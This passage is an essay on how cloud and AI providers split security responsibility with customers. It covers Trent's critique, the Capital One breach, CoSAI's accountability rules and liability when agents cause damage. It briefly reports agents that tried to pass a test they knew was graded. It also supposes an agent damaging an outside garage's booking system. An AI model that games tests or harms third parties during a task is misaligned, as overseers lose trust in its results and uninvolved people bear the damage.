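*The Shared Responsibility Model Is a Shared Blame Model* (Trent, 2026) argues against the way cloud providers divide responsibility for security with their customers. Trent accepts that customers should be responsible for their own settings, accounts and data, but the provider designs the settings. It often chooses defaults that make its service quick to adopt, offers many options and keeps changing them, so even a competent team can leave something open by mistake. After a breach, the provider can say that its service worked as configured, and the customer can say that the configuration was too hard to get right. Trent points out that both may be correct, and that the customer still bears most of the loss.

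Trent's main example is the 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One. An attacker got past a misconfigured firewall and used an account role with excessive permissions to reach sensitive data stored on AWS. The attacker had not broken into AWS's own infrastructure, so under the shared responsibility model the failure was mainly the bank's. Capital One later paid an $80 million penalty to a banking regulator and agreed to a $190 million settlement with customers. At least one US senator asked whether AWS should have made such configurations harder to create.

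The criticism applies to AI products at least as strongly. An insurer can't inspect a hosted model the way a bank can inspect its own firewall settings. The software company that sells to the insurer may also pass on the model company's defaults without fully understanding them. If the claims assistant could read every file in an insurer's system by default, many insurers would probably leave it that way.

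Trent also gives the arguments for the present division. Providers can't check every customer's design, and strict defaults would block some legitimate uses. If providers had unlimited liability for their customers' mistakes, they would raise prices and release new features more slowly. Some customers would neglect their own part of the work whatever the defaults were. These are good reasons not to make the model company pay for every loss, but they don't justify a low limit on its liability for losses it caused itself.

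CoSAI responds to the problem of blame by requiring one accountable party for each activity, because it considers unassigned duties worse. For example, it warns that nobody watches for AI tools that staff use without approval if the security team, business departments and suppliers each think this is someone else's job.

The three incidents give each side some support. The flaw in Anthropic's sample program is the best evidence for CoSAI, because thousands of developers had taken on a duty that many may not have known about. The Drift breach supports Trent, because Salesloft's customers still bore the cost of the clean-up even though it was fairly clear that Salesloft should have protected the tokens it held. Copilot's flaw suggests that it helps to make a repair the responsibility of whichever company can do it once for everybody.

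CoSAI wants to establish who does the work, while Trent objects mainly to who designs the product and who bears the cost, so a company could agree with both. A clear list of duties helps the insurer, which needs it to prove that a supplier broke its promise. But a supplier with much more bargaining power than its customer can use the same list to move duties onto that customer, and a long list of customer duties gives the supplier more ways to argue that the customer was at fault.

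Some providers have begun to accept part of the criticism. Trent cites Google Cloud, which has said that the traditional model "stops short" and prefers the term "shared fate". It argues that customers need secure settings from the start and specific advice on how to use them. Microsoft has also been working on safer defaults. However, under the standard terms in the table, neither company would bear much of a customer's loss from an expensive breach.

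Agents make it harder to decide who pays. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that suppliers and customers need to settle who can authorise an agent's actions, who can stop it, who can prove what it did and who pays for the damage. One of its examples is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test and knew they would be graded. According to SiliconANGLE, this was neither a malicious attack nor a simple error by an agent acting within its permissions.

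An agent can harm a company that has no contract with anyone in the chain. If the claims assistant damaged a garage's booking system while trying to verify a repair estimate, the garage would have no matrix to consult, and no liability limit would restrict its claim. It might have to prove which company was at fault, using records that only the insurer and its suppliers have. The insurer and the software company can agree in advance who will preserve the agent's records, who will handle an outsider's claim and how they will divide the payment afterwards. The outsider could then get compensation from one of them without waiting for the others to resolve their dispute.
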